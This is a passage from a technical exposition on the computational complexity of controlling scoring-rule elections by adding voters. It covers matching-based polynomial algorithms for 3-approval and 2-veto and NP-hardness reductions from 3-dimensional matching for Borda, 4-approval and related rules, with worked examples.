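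The obstacle is rounding. A ballot whose two rivals both lie in {a, b, c} uses two of the group's three units of capacity, so only one such ballot fits and one unit is left over. In general, if the capacities in a group add up to B, at most ⌊B/2⌋ chosen edges can lie inside the group. Huang and Pettie state a more general version that also counts some of the edges leaving the group. Together with the capacities, these limits describe b-matchings exactly, so they account for every case in which the chair fails.

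With k = 4, the rounding is no longer a problem. The score of p reaches 4, every rival has room for two points, and the chair can add all three ballots from the first triangle and any one from the second.

Jack Edmonds's blossom algorithm deals with odd cycles in ordinary matching by shrinking each troublesome cycle to a single vertex and continuing the search. To use it here, one has to turn a b-matching problem into an ordinary one. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2023), in *Using Weighted Matching to Solve 2-Approval/Veto Control and Bribery*, describe a construction by W. T. Tutte that does this, as well as a device that fixes the number of chosen ballots. Their paper uses both to solve a different problem, replacing voters under 2-approval, which a later section covers, but they work for 3-approval too:

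1. Add an extra vertex x to absorb unused capacity. Its capacity is the sum of the rivals' capacities minus 2j. Join each rival to x by as many parallel edges as the rival's capacity. If all capacities must now be used up exactly, the solution contains exactly j ballot edges.
2. Replace each vertex v that has d edges and capacity b(v) by d new vertices, one for each edge, plus d − b(v) padding vertices. Join every padding vertex to all d of the new vertices.
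3. Join the new vertices that represent the two ends of each original edge.
4. Look for a perfect matching, which is a matching that includes every vertex.

The padding vertices at v have to pair with d − b(v) of the new vertices there, leaving exactly b(v), the capacity of v, to pair along original edges. In the five-candidate instance, x has capacity 5 − 4 = 1, and the final graph has 34 vertices. A perfect matching in it has 17 edges, of which 14 are padding, one leads to x, and two are the ballots the chair should add.

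The construction proves that the problem is in P, but it makes the graph much larger. Huang and Pettie work on the original graph instead. For E edges with capacities that sum to Φ, their running time is proportional to E√Φ, apart from an extremely slowly growing factor that Gabow (2021) removed in *Blocking Trails for f-factors of Multigraphs*. A rival's capacity never needs to exceed its number of edges, so Φ is at most 2E, and E√Φ is at most about 1.4 million for 10,000 useful ballots.

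### 2-veto as a covering problem

Under 2-veto, as under veto, the chair adds only ballots that do not veto p, so p's number of vetoes stays fixed.

The graph again has a vertex for each rival and an edge for each useful ballot. A veto harms the rival, so the chair now wants many edges at the strong rivals. The demand b(v) is now the number of additional vetoes rival v needs to draw level with p, or 0 if it already has at least as many. A b-edge cover is a set of edges that includes at least b(v) edges at every vertex v. Control succeeds exactly when the smallest b-edge cover has at most k edges. The algorithm does not need to guess how many ballots to add, because extra ballots of this kind never harm p.

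Suppose two registered voters veto {p, d} and one vetoes {b, c}. Then p and d have 2 vetoes each, b and c have 1 each, and a has none. The demands are 2 for a, 1 each for b and c, and 0 for d. The pool has ballots vetoing {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, and k = 2.

Adding {a, b} and {a, c} meets all the demands with two ballots. All five candidates then have 2 vetoes, and p wins the tie. A greedy chair might start with {b, c}, which meets two demands at once, but would then need three ballots in total, because a still needs two vetoes and each ballot vetoes a at most once.

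The total demand is 4, and each ballot that meets two demands at once saves the chair one ballot. The best plan therefore uses as many such ballots as possible, which is a b-matching problem with the demands as capacities, and then adds one ballot for each unit of demand still unmet. If the pool contains enough vetoes against each rival, the size of the smallest cover is the total demand minus the size of the largest b-matching. Lin uses this relationship to show that the covering problem is in P. In the example, the largest b-matching is {ab, ac}, so the smallest cover has 4 − 2 = 2 edges. Starting with bc leaves no other ballot that can meet two demands, so the resulting cover has 4 − 1 = 3 edges.

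Huang and Pettie describe another way to get from covers to matchings, by choosing which ballots to leave out. If a appears on three useful ballots and needs two vetoes, the chair can leave out at most one of them. The corresponding limits for b, c and d are 2, 1 and 2. The largest set of ballots within these limits is {ad, bc, bd}, so the chair can leave out these three and must add the other two, ab and ac.

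### Two unequal top scores

The remaining rules of the form (α, β, 0, …, 0) have α > β > 0. We call a useful ballot a first-place ballot if it ranks p first and a second-place ballot if it ranks p second. We say that it names the rival in the other of the top two positions.

A ballot that ranks p first and a second gives α points to p and β to a, so p gains α − β on a and α on everyone else. A ballot that ranks a first and p second gives α points to a and β to p, so p loses α − β to a but gains β on everyone else. When p trails a badly, a ballot that ranks another rival first and p second can be worth more to p than one that ranks p first and a second. Under (3, 2, 0, …, 0), p gains 2 points on a from such a ballot instead of 1.

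The chair therefore cannot simply prefer first-place ballots. But Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that enough *different* first-place ballots are always at least as good as the same number of second-place ballots. Choose a whole number ℓ with ℓ(α − β) ≥ β, and compare two additions:

- Adding ℓ first-place ballots that name ℓ different rivals gives p ℓα points. Each of these rivals gets β, so p gains ℓα − β on each of them, and ℓα on all other rivals.
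- Adding ℓ second-place ballots gives p ℓβ points, so p gains at most ℓβ on any rival.

The first-place ballots are at least as good if ℓα − β ≥ ℓβ, or equivalently ℓ(α − β) ≥ β. For (3, 2, 0, …, 0), ℓ = 2 is enough. Two first-place ballots that name different rivals gain p at least 6 − 2 = 4 points on every rival, and two second-place ballots gain at most 4. If both first-place ballots named the same rival a, p would gain only 2 points on a.

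Now take any winning choice of ballots. If it includes ℓ second-place ballots and leaves out ℓ first-place ballots that name different rivals, the chair can exchange them and p still wins. Each exchange increases the number of first-place ballots, so the process must end. If p can win at all, p can therefore win with a choice that has at least one of these properties:

- It uses fewer than ℓ second-place ballots.
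- The first-place ballots it leaves out name fewer than ℓ different rivals.

To find choices with few second-place ballots, the algorithm tries every set of fewer than ℓ second-place ballots and completes each set greedily with first-place ballots. To find choices that leave out few kinds of first-place ballot, it tries every group of fewer than ℓ rivals and every combination of how many first-place ballots naming each of them to leave unused. For each combination, it adds all the other first-place ballots and completes the choice greedily with second-place ballots. Since ℓ depends only on the rule, the number of trials is polynomial in the size of the pool. If k is smaller than ℓ, the algorithm can try every set of at most k ballots.

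The greedy completion works much like the algorithm for 2-approval. For each number j of further ballots that the limit allows, p's final score is known. If these are first-place ballots, each gives β points to a single rival, so the number that can name a given rival is its room divided by β, rounded down. If they are second-place ballots, the divisor is α. The completion succeeds if no rival is already ahead of p's final score and at least j ballots are available within these limits. With second-place ballots the algorithm must try every j, because one more ballot can push the rival it names ahead of p.

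### A worked example with scores 3 and 2

In this example, the rule is (3, 2, 0, …, 0) and p's rivals are a, b, c and d. Of the three registered voters, one ranks a first and b second, one ranks c first and a second, and one ranks d first and a second. The scores are 7 for a, 3 each for c and d, 2 for b and 0 for p. At most three of the five ballots in the pool can be added. The table shows how many points p gains on each rival from each type of ballot, and how many p needs.

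| Ballot | Number in pool | Gain on a | Gain on b | Gain on c | Gain on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p first, a second | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| p first, b second | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| c first, p second | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| d first, p second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Needed by p | | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Since ℓ = 2, the algorithm first tries choices with at most one second-place ballot. With none, three first-place ballots bring p to 9 points. Candidate a can then gain at most 2 points, so only one added ballot can name it. The pool has only one ballot that names b, which leaves the chair with two ballots instead of the three needed. With the second-place ballot that names c, p has 2 points, and two more first-place ballots bring it to 8. Now a can gain only 1 point, so no added ballot can name it, and the single ballot that names b is not enough. The second-place ballot that names d fails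 in the same way. Adding fewer than three ballots also fails, because p never reaches a's 7 points.

The algorithm then tries choices in which all the unused first-place ballots name the same rival. Suppose both ballots that name a stay unused. The chair adds the one that names b, bringing p to 3 points and b to 4. Two second-place ballots would bring p to 7, level with a. Candidates c and d can each gain 4 points without passing p, so each can take one first place, worth 3 points. The pool has one ballot that ranks p second behind c and one that ranks p second behind d, so the completion succeeds. The final scores are 7 for p and a, 6 for c and d, and 4 for b.

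This is the only winning choice, because no other three ballots let p gain 7 points on a. A chair who always preferred first-place ballots would have missed it.

The larger ℓ is, the more sets of second-place ballots the method may have to try. If α is at least 2β, as under (2, 1, 0, …, 0), then ℓ = 1, and the chair should never use a second-place ballot while a first-place ballot is left. Under (10, 9, 0, …, 0), ℓ is 9. If the pool has 100 second-place ballots that all name different rivals, there are about 200 billion sets of at most eight to try. The problem is still in P, because the exponent in the running time does not change as the election grows, but this method would be slow in practice.

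### Votes given as counts

So far the pool has been a list with one entry per voter. A shorter format lists each distinct ballot once, with the number of voters who cast it, so a billion identical ballots take up one ranking and a ten-digit number instead of a billion lines. An algorithm that handles the voters one by one runs in polynomial time with the first format but not with the second.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* that control by adding voters nevertheless stays in P for every easy pure scoring rule. The greedy algorithms need little change. The chair computes how many ballots of each kind to add and adds them together instead of one at a time.

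For 3-approval, a graph with one edge per voter would be too large. A single edge between x and y is enough if its capacity is the number of voters who approve p, x and y. The problem is then a capacitated b-matching, which limits edges as well as vertices and can also be solved in polynomial time. For 2-veto, the same change leads to a capacitated b-edge cover. The flow network for the first-last rule already has capacities, so it needs no change.

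The rule (α, β, 0, …, 0) takes more work, because the original algorithm tries every value of j and every possible number of unused ballots. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra make these numbers the unknowns of an integer program, a system of linear inequalities whose solutions must be whole numbers. For first-place ballots, let s(c) be the score of candidate c before the final additions and n(c) the number of available first-place ballots that name c. The condition is

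Σ min(⌊(s(p) + jα − s(c)) / β⌋, n(c)) ≥ j,

where the sum runs over all rivals c and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Also, no rival may already be ahead of p's final score s(p) + jα. In the worked example with j = 3, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the condition fails, as it did before.

When a choice leaves out few kinds of first-place ballot, the integer program has at most ℓ unknowns. One is the number of second-place ballots to add, and the others, at most ℓ − 1, count the unused first-place ballots that name each chosen rival. Integer programming is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that it is in P when the number of unknowns is fixed. His result applies because ℓ depends only on the rule.

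When identical voters are given as a count, the chair can add three out of ten, but a single voter of weight 10 brings all ten votes or none. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra report that with weighted voters, control is NP-complete for every pure scoring rule except plurality, 2-approval, veto and the trivial rule. Control is therefore hard for 3-approval, 2-veto and the first-last rule with weights, but not with counts.

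### Where the methods stop

The swaps that repair a bad choice under 3-approval stop working well under 4-approval, where ballots correspond to triples of rivals instead of edges. Under 3-approval, removing a ballot to make room at one rival frees room at only one other, so the repair continues along a single path. Under 4-approval, it frees room at two others, so the repair can branch at every step and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. This branching explains only why the matching method fails. Lin's hardness proofs show that no polynomial-time method exists for 4-approval or 3-veto unless P = NP.

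Unequal scores for the top three places cause a similar problem. Under (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), removing a ballot that gave a rival 2 points can make room for two ballots that give it 1 point each, so the repair can branch again. A rival's capacity is also no longer a number of edges, because room for 2 points can be filled by one ballot worth 2 points or two ballots worth 1 point each. Weighted 3-approval is hard for much the same reason, because a heavy voter takes up more room at both rivals than a light one.

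## Proving hardness when many positions carry different scores

Control by adding voters is NP-complete under Borda, 4-approval and 3-veto because, with seven or more candidates, all three rules give more points for fourth place than for third-from-last place. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved hardness for every pure scoring rule with this property by a reduction from 3-dimensional matching, which is NP-complete. The reduction turns each triple in the matching problem into one ballot in the pool and uses registered ballots to give every candidate a specific starting score.

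### 3-dimensional matching

An instance of 3-dimensional matching consists of three sets X, Y and Z with q elements each, and a list of n triples, each containing one element from each set. The problem is to decide whether the list has a cover, which is a choice of q triples that together contain every element exactly once.

Suppose a school has two tutors (x1 and x2), two courses (y1 and y2) and two rooms (z1 and z2), and the timetable allows only these combinations:

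- T1 = (x1, y1, z1)
- T2 = (x1, y2, z2)
- T3 = (x2, y1, z1)
- T4 = (x2, y2, z1)

T2 and T3 form a cover, and no other pair does. T1 and T4 come close, but both contain z1 and neither contains z2. In general, q triples have 3q places for 3q elements, so they form a cover if no element appears twice or, equivalently, if no element is missing. The proofs below use both conditions.

With two sets, the triples become pairs, and a matching algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. With three sets the problem is NP-complete, a result that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra credit to Richard Karp (1972). They note that it stays NP-complete when every element appears in exactly three triples, so the hardness does not depend on any element being in many triples.

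### 4-approval and 3-veto

Lin's short proofs for these two rules start from exact cover by 3-sets, which generalizes 3-dimensional matching by allowing a triple to contain any three elements of a single 3q-element set. The same constructions work from 3-dimensional matching. In both proofs, the limit k on added voters is q, and q is at least 2.

For 4-approval, the candidates are p and the 3q elements. The registered ballots approve only elements and give each of them q − 1 points, so p starts with none. For each triple, the pool contains a ballot that approves p and the triple's three elements. If a cover exists, the chair can add the ballots for its q triples, and all candidates tie with q points.

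Conversely, suppose p can win. The chair must add at least one ballot, because p starts behind. That ballot raises three elements to q points, so p needs q points too, and the chair must add q ballots. No element can then gain two points without passing p, so no two of the q triples share an element, and the triples form a cover.

For 3-veto, the candidates are p, two others p′ and p″, and the elements. A single registered ballot vetoes p, p′ and p″. For each triple, the pool contains a ballot vetoing its three elements. Each element needs at least one veto to tie with p, and q ballots contain 3q vetoes, so p wins only if the added triples form a cover.

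In the 4-approval proof with q = 2, the six elements need one point each from the registered voters, but each ballot approves four candidates, and six is not a multiple of four. Lin therefore first adds triples of new elements to the instance. With q = 4, for example, 12 elements need three points each, which nine ballots can supply.

Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra adapted this proof to conformant manipulation, in which strategic voters may cast only rankings that other voters have already cast. The ballots built from the triples therefore count from the start. Because every element is in exactly three triples, these ballots give 3q points to p and 3 to each element. Another 4q − 4 ballots for each element bring it to 4q − 1. The q strategic voters can bring p to 4q, so each element can again gain at most one point without overtaking p.

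Under Borda, a ballot that ranks p, x, y and z at the top gives x, y and z different numbers of points and also gives points to nearly every other candidate. The starting scores in a hardness proof must offset all these differences, so the proof needs a general way to build registered ballots that produce the required scores.

### Building registered ballots with chosen scores

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor call the registered ballots in such a hardness proof "setup votes". The chair cannot change or remove them, so they fix the starting scores. In control by deleting voters, the chair can remove any ballot, which makes hardness more difficult to prove.

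The construction starts with any ballot over m candidates. Moving the last candidate to the top and every other candidate down one place gives a second ballot, and repeating this gives m ballots in all. Each candidate occupies each position exactly once, so all candidates have the same total score. If i is a higher position than j, swapping the candidates in these positions on one ballot transfers αi − αj points from the candidate who was in position i to the other and changes nobody else's score.

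With three candidates and the vector (2, 1, 0), the shifted ballots are:

- a > b > c
- c > a > b
- b > c > a

Each candidate has 3 points. Swapping a and b in the top ballot gives b > a > c and moves α1 − α2 = 1 point from a to b, so b has 4 points, c has 3 and a has 2. Swapping a and c instead gives c > b > a and moves α1 − α3 = 2 points from a to c, so c has 5, b has 3 and a has 1.

These transfers cannot produce every combination of scores. Under (2, 1, 0), for example, no set of ballots leaves a and b tied with c one point ahead. Each ballot awards 3 points in total, so the three scores must add up to a multiple of 3, but scores of x, x and x + 1 add up to 3x + 1.

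A dummy candidate d solves this problem by supplying the points for every transfer, so any other candidate can gain points without affecting the rest. The score of d does not matter as long as d cannot win. To lower one candidate relative to the others, the construction raises all the others except d. At the end, it transfers the same large amount from d to every other candidate, which keeps the differences among them unchanged and leaves d too far behind to win with k added ballots.

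Suppose the candidates are p, a and d, the vector is (2, 1, 0), the add limit is 2, and a should start 3 points ahead of p. Two transfers from d to a, one of 2 points and one of 1 point, produce this lead. But d is then only 3 points behind p and could gain 4 points on p from two added ballots that rank d first and p last. Two more transfers, one of 2 points from d to p and one of 2 points from d to a, prevent this without changing a's lead. The four transfers use 12 ballots, and the scores are 14 for p, 17 for a and 5 for d.

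The reduction must write out every ballot, so the number of ballots has to be polynomial. Under the vector (1,000,000, 1, 0, …, 0), one transfer can move a million points, but moving half a million takes 500,000 transfers of one point each, even though the number has only six digits. The lemma of Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore requires each candidate's starting score to be a short combination of the rule's own scores, such as 3α1 − 2α5. The lemma then gives a polynomial-time construction of the ballots, however large the scores are. Every candidate except the dummy also receives the same offset, which does not affect who wins.

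### Imitating 3-veto

The general proof has two reductions, and which one applies depends on where in the vector the scores drop. The veto imitation requires α(3q+1) > α(m−2). The election has m = 6q candidates:

- the preferred candidate p
- the 3q elements, numbered s1 to s3q, with X first, then Y, then Z
- 3q − 1 dummies, numbered d1 to d(3q−1)

The add limit is again q, and q is again at least 2. For each triple (x, y, z), the pool contains one ballot, arranged as follows:

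1. p is in first place.
2. The elements s1, …, s3q fill places 2 to 3q+1 in numerical order, but d1, d2 and d3 stand in for x, y and z.
3. The remaining dummies come next.
4. x, y and z take the last three places, in that order.

Dummies take the places of the missing elements, so the other elements never move up or down, and each element has only two possible gains. The element si earns N = α(i+1) from a ballot whose triple does not contain it. From a ballot whose triple contains it, it earns V, which is α(m−2) for an element of X, α(m−1) for one of Y and αm for one of Z. V is fixed for each element because X, Y and Z are separate sets. In exact cover by 3-sets, the same element could be first in one triple and last in another, so V could vary between ballots.

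Relative to p, which starts at 0, each element starts with

qα1 − (q − 1)N − V

points. This equals (q − 1)(α1 − N) + (α1 − V), which is a sum of q gaps between scores in the vector, so q transfers from a dummy produce it. All the elements together need 3q² transfers of 6q ballots each, or 18q³ registered ballots. For q = 100 that is 18 million, which is a lot but still polynomial. The dummies need no further attention, because they start no higher than p. Since p is first on every ballot in the pool, no candidate can ever gain on p.

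Suppose the chair adds j ballots, and c of them have the element s in the last three places. Then s gains cV + (j − c)N and p gains jα1. Adding the starting score, the final lead of s over p is

(q − j)(α1 − N) + (1 − c)(N − V).

If a cover exists, the chair adds its ballots. Then j = q and c = 1 for every element, so every lead is 0 and p wins in a tie. (Making p win alone requires slightly lower starting scores for the rivals, which a later section covers.)

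Now suppose that p wins after the chair adds at most q ballots. The term (q − j)(α1 − N) is never negative. N is at least α(3q+1) and V is at most α(m−2), so the condition α(3q+1) > α(m−2) gives N > V for every element. An element with c = 0 would therefore finish at least N − V points ahead of p. Since p wins, every element must appear in at least one added triple. The chair added at most q triples, and together they contain all 3q elements, so there are exactly q of them, each element appears once, and the triples form a cover.

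### Borda with twelve candidates

The school example has q = 2, so the election has 12 candidates and the Borda vector is (11, 10, …, 1, 0). Seventh place earns 5 points and tenth place earns 2, so the veto imitation applies. The elements in numerical order are x1, x2, y1, y2, z1 and z2, and there are five dummies. The pool contains four ballots:

- T1: p > d1 > x2 > d2 > y2 > d3 > z2 > d4 > d5 > x1 > y1 > z1
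- T2: p > d1 > x2 > y1 > d2 > z1 > d3 > d4 > d5 > x1 > y2 > z2
- T3: p > x1 > d1 > d2 > y2 > d3 > z2 > d4 > d5 > x2 > y1 > z1
- T4: p > x1 > d1 > y1 > d2 > d3 > z2 > d4 > d5 > x2 > y2 > z1

The formula for the starting scores becomes 22 − N − V. The table shows these scores, what each candidate gains from a ballot, and two possible outcomes when the chair adds two ballots.

| Candidate | Start | Gain if not in the triple | Gain if in the triple | After T2 and T3 | After T1 and T4 |
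|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 11 | – | 22 | 22 |
| x1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| x2 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| y1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| y2 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| z1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 16 |
| z2 | 17 | 5 | 0 | 22 | 27 |

T2 and T3 are the cover, and adding them produces a seven-way tie that includes p. If T1 and T4 are added instead, z2 beats p because neither ballot puts z2 near the bottom. The other four pairs fail in the same way, since each leaves out at least one element, which finishes 5 to 8 points ahead of p. Adding only one ballot also fails. After T2 alone, for example, p has 11 points and y1 has 21.

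The registered ballots come from 12 transfers, two for each element. To give x1 its 10 points, for example, one transfer swaps x1 in second place with a dummy in first, which moves 1 point, and the other swaps x1 in tenth place with a dummy in first, which moves 9. Each transfer takes 12 ballots, so there are 144 in all. They give p a total of 792 points and z2 a total of 809. If d5 is the dummy in every transfer, it has 711.

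The construction specifies only which positions to swap, so these 144 ballots do not depend on the sizes of the Borda scores. The same registered ballots and pool work for any 12-candidate vector in which seventh place earns more than tenth, including Dowdall and 3-veto. The starting scores differ between rules, but the formula for the leads still holds.

Control by adding voters was known to be hard under Borda before the general theorem. Russell (2007) studied the control of Borda elections, "apparently for the first time", in *Complexity of control of Borda count elections*. In *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues credit Russell with proving that adding voters is hard when all voters count equally, and they use a similar technique to prove that bribery under Borda is NP-complete.

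Later work showed that the Borda problem does not become much easier when only a few voters may be added. Zhou, Wang and Guo (2024), in *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates*, list it as W[2]-hard in the number of added votes, a result they credit to Liu and Zhu. Trying every set of at most k ballots from a pool of n takes roughly n^k steps. W[2]-hardness means that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can solve the problem in time f(k) times a power of the input size whose exponent does not depend on k, where f is a function of k alone.

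### Imitating 4-approval

The veto imitation fails under 4-approval. All places from the fifth down earn 0, so an element that sits in seventh place or lower gains nothing whether or not it is in the triple. The approval imitation instead puts the triple's elements just below p. It requires α4 > α(3q+1), and it uses the same candidates and the same add limit. The ballot for a triple (x, y, z) is arranged as follows:

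1. p is first, followed by x, y and z.
2. The dummies from d4 on fill the places from the fifth to the 3q-th.
3. The elements s1, …, s3q fill the last 3q places in numerical order, with d1, d2 and d3 standing in for x, y and z.

Each element si again earns one of two scores. If the triple contains si, the element earns a high score H, which is α2, α3 or α4 depending on whether si belongs to X, Y or Z. Otherwise it earns a low score L = α(3q+i). Its starting score relative to p is qα1 − (q − 1)L − H, which again takes q transfers. The condition α4 > α(3q+1) ensures that H is greater than L for every element.

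If the chair adds j ballots and c of them have s near the top, the final lead of s over p is

(q − j)(α1 − L) + (c − 1)(H − L).

A cover again makes every lead 0, so p wins in a tie.

The other direction needs an extra step to show that the chair cannot succeed by adding fewer than q ballots, because leaving an element out no longer hurts p. If the chair adds no ballots, every element leads p by (q − 1)(α1 − L) + (α1 − H), which is positive because q is at least 2 and α1 is greater than L. If the chair adds at least one ballot but fewer than q, each element of an added triple leads p by at least α1 − L. The chair must therefore add exactly q ballots for p to win. An element that appears in two of them leads p by at least H − L, so no element appears twice, and the q triples form a cover.

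Borda also satisfies the condition for this reduction, because with 12 candidates fourth place earns 8 points and seventh place earns 5. In the school example, the starting scores for x1, x2, y1, y2, z1 and z2 are 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 14. Adding T2 and T3 again brings all six to 22, level with p. Adding T1 and T4 fails because z1 is near the top twice and finishes with 13 + 8 + 8 = 29 points, beating p. Under the veto imitation, the same choice failed because z2 was missing.

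### Why one of the reductions always applies

Since m = 6q, place 3q+1 lies between fourth place and third-from-last place, so

α4 ≥ α(3q+1) ≥ α(m−2).

If α4 > α(m−2), then at least one of α(3q+1) > α(m−2) and α4 > α(3q+1) must hold. The veto imitation works if the first holds, and the approval imitation works if the second does.

A pure rule keeps the property α4 > α(m−2) as candidates are added, so the only remaining instances of 3-dimensional matching are those too small for it to hold. The reduction enlarges such an instance by adding a new element to each of the three sets and one triple made of the three new elements. Every cover must contain this triple, so the answer stays the same while q grows by 1. Repeating this a fixed number of times is enough, since the number of candidates required depends only on the rule.

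The table shows for which values of q each reduction works under some of the hard rules.

| Rule | Veto imitation | Approval imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and Dowdall | every q ≥ 2 | every q ≥ 2 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2, 1, …, 1, 0, 0, 0) | every q ≥ 2 | every q ≥ 2 |
| 3-veto | every q ≥ 2 | never |
| 4-approval | never | every q ≥ 2 |
| Approval of the top half | never | every q ≥ 2 |
| Formula One since 2010 | only q = 2 and q = 3 | every q ≥ 2 |

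For each of these rules, one of the two reductions is enough. Some pure rules need both, such as a rule that, with 6q candidates, gives one point to each of the top 3q places for some values of q and to each of the top 3q + 1 places for others. Place 3q + 1 earns nothing in the first case, so only the approval imitation works, and one point in the second, so only the veto imitation works. The rule can be pure because each step from 6q to 6q + 6 candidates inserts six scores, and three of them can be ones if the rule stays in the same case, or two or four if it switches.

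If such a rule switched at every step, adding one triple to the instance would always reach a size at which a given reduction works. But the switches can also be as far apart as the hard vectors in the earlier example of a non-pure rule, and then no polynomial-time reduction can reach the next switch. In that case neither imitation can handle every instance alone, so the reduction has to use whichever one works at the given size.

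Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore call each of the two theorems a "partial" reduction. The complete reduction first enlarges the instance if necessary. It then computes the rule's vector for 6q candidates, checks which of the two inequalities is strict, and builds the corresponding election. It uses purity only to guarantee that one of the inequalities is strict for every large enough q.

Both reductions need fourth place to score more than third-from-last place. If the two scores were equal, placing a triple at either end of the ballot would not give all three of its elements different scores from the elements in the middle. The exception would be x when the triple is in the last three places, and z when it is just below p.

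## Proving hardness when only the end positions carry different scores

The remaining normalised vectors have the form (α1, α2, α3, α4, …, α4, α5, 0), so only the first three and last two scores can differ from the middle score α4. Hemaspaandra and colleagues handle these vectors with several reductions from 3-dimensional matching.

Each reduction depends on how many rivals one ballot can score differently from p. If it can do this for three rivals, one ballot can represent a whole triple. If it can do this for only two, the reduction has to spread each triple over several ballots and prevent the chair from adding only some of them. In every reduction, registered ballots fix the starting scores as in the previous section, and a dummy candidate d starts too far behind to win. As before, q is the size of each of the three sets and n is the number of triples.

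### One ballot per triple

Suppose that second place earns more than the middle score and that the middle score is positive (α2 > α4 > 0), as in the club rule (5, 3, 1, …, 1, 0). For each triple (x, y, z), the pool contains one ballot that ranks x first, y second and z last. Two dummies take third place and second-to-last place on every ballot, so the proof does not depend on α3 or α5. All other candidates, including p, take the middle positions. At most q ballots may be added.

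Relative to p, this ballot moves x up by α1 − α4, moves y up by α2 − α4 and moves z down by α4. The starting scores, with p at 0, are:

- −(α1 − α4) for each element of X
- −(α2 − α4) for each element of Y
- α4 for each element of Z

If a cover exists, the chair adds the q corresponding ballots, and every element ties with p. Conversely, suppose p wins after the chair adds at most q ballots. All q elements of Z start ahead of p, and each ballot lowers only one of them, so the chair must have added exactly q ballots, each with a different element of Z in last place. No element of X can be first twice, because it would finish α1 − α4 ahead of p, and no element of Y can be second twice for the same reason. The q triples are therefore disjoint and form a cover.

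The school example from the previous section had the triples T1 = (x1, y1, z1), T2 = (x1, y2, z2), T3 = (x2, y1, z1) and T4 = (x2, y2, z1). Under the club rule, x1 and x2 start 4 points behind p, y1 and y2 start 2 behind, and z1 and z2 start 1 ahead. Adding the voters for the cover, T2 and T3, brings all six level with p. Adding the voters for T2 and T4 instead leaves y2 ahead by 2 points, because both triples contain it. Adding those for T1 and T4 leaves z2 with its 1-point lead, because both triples contain z1 instead.

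The proof needs both inequalities. If α4 were 0, the elements of Z would start tied with p, and p would win before the chair added anyone. If α2 were equal to α4, second place would be worth no more than a middle place, and T2 and T4 would make p win even though they share y2. The chair would then only need to pair up the elements of X and Z, which a matching algorithm does in polynomial time.

When α2 = α4, the vector is (α1, α2, …, α2, α5, 0). If α1 > α2 > α5, as under (2, 1, …, 1, 0, 0), y can move to the other end of the ballot. The ballot for a triple then ranks x first, y second-to-last and z last, with everyone else in the middle. Relative to p, x gains α1 − α2, y loses α2 − α5 and z loses α2. The starting scores are −(α1 − α2) for elements of X, α2 − α5 for elements of Y and α2 for elements of Z, and the limit on added voters is again q.

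Adding the ballots of a cover makes all the scores equal, as before. Conversely, every element of Y and Z starts ahead of p and has to lose points, and q ballots can lower all 2q of these elements only if none appears twice. An element of X ranked first on two ballots would beat p, so no element of X repeats either, and the q triples form a cover. The second-to-last score may be 0, because the proof compares α5 only with α2.

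If α1 were equal to α2, first place would earn no extra points, and T1 and T2 would succeed even though both contain x1. If α5 were equal to α2, the elements of Y would start with the same score as p, and p would need no ballots against them, so T2 and T4 would succeed.

### Three unequal rewards

Now suppose exactly three places earn points, so the vector is (α, β, γ, 0, …, 0) with γ > 0. Medal points (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) have this form. A ballot that gives p no points cannot help p, so on every useful ballot p takes one of the three scoring places and two rivals take the others.

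When α is greater than γ, the two rivals can receive different numbers of points. The matching method for 3-approval then no longer applies, and control is NP-complete.

The reduction gives each triple (x, y, z) two helper candidates, h and h′, and puts four ballots in the pool:

1. x > p > h
2. y > p > h
3. z > p > h′
4. h > p > h′

The remaining candidates follow in any order and earn no points. In the intended solution, the chair adds ballots 1 to 3 for each triple in the cover and ballot 4 for each triple outside it. A cover has q triples and leaves out n − q, so the chair adds 3q + (n − q) = n + 2q ballots, which is the add limit.

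The proof can rely only on α and γ being different, because the middle score β may equal α, as in (2, 2, 1, 0, …, 0), or γ, as in (2, 1, 1, 0, …, 0). Every pool ballot therefore ranks p second, so the two rivals receive α and γ.

#### Starting scores and the term min(α, 2γ)

Apart from a common offset, the starting scores are:

- p: α + 2γ
- each element: (n + 2q)β + 2γ
- each h: (n + 2q)β + min(α, 2γ)
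- each h′: (n + 2q)β + α + γ

They are easier to understand as room, the number of points a rival can gain without overtaking p. If the chair adds n + 2q ballots, p finishes with (n + 2q)β + α + 2γ points. Each element then has room for α points, which is one first place. Each h′ has room for γ points, which is one third place. Each h has room for α + 2γ − min(α, 2γ) = max(α, 2γ) points.

An h therefore has room for one first place, which it needs if its triple is outside the cover, or for two third places, which it needs if its triple is in the cover. The minimum is needed because either of these can be worth more, depending on the rule. But an h never has room for both a first place and a third place, because together they are worth α + γ, which is greater than α because γ > 0 and greater than 2γ because α > γ. This prevents the chair from treating a triple as partly in the cover and partly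 outside it.

| Rule | One first place | Two third places | Room of h | First and third place together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 1, 0, …, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 2, 2, 0, …, 0) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3-approval | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under 3-approval the last two columns are equal, so the proof does not apply.

#### Why a win requires a cover

If a cover exists, the chair adds the n + 2q ballots described above. Each element is ranked first on one of them, each h′ is ranked third on one, and each h is ranked either first on one or third on two. No candidate exceeds their room, so p wins.

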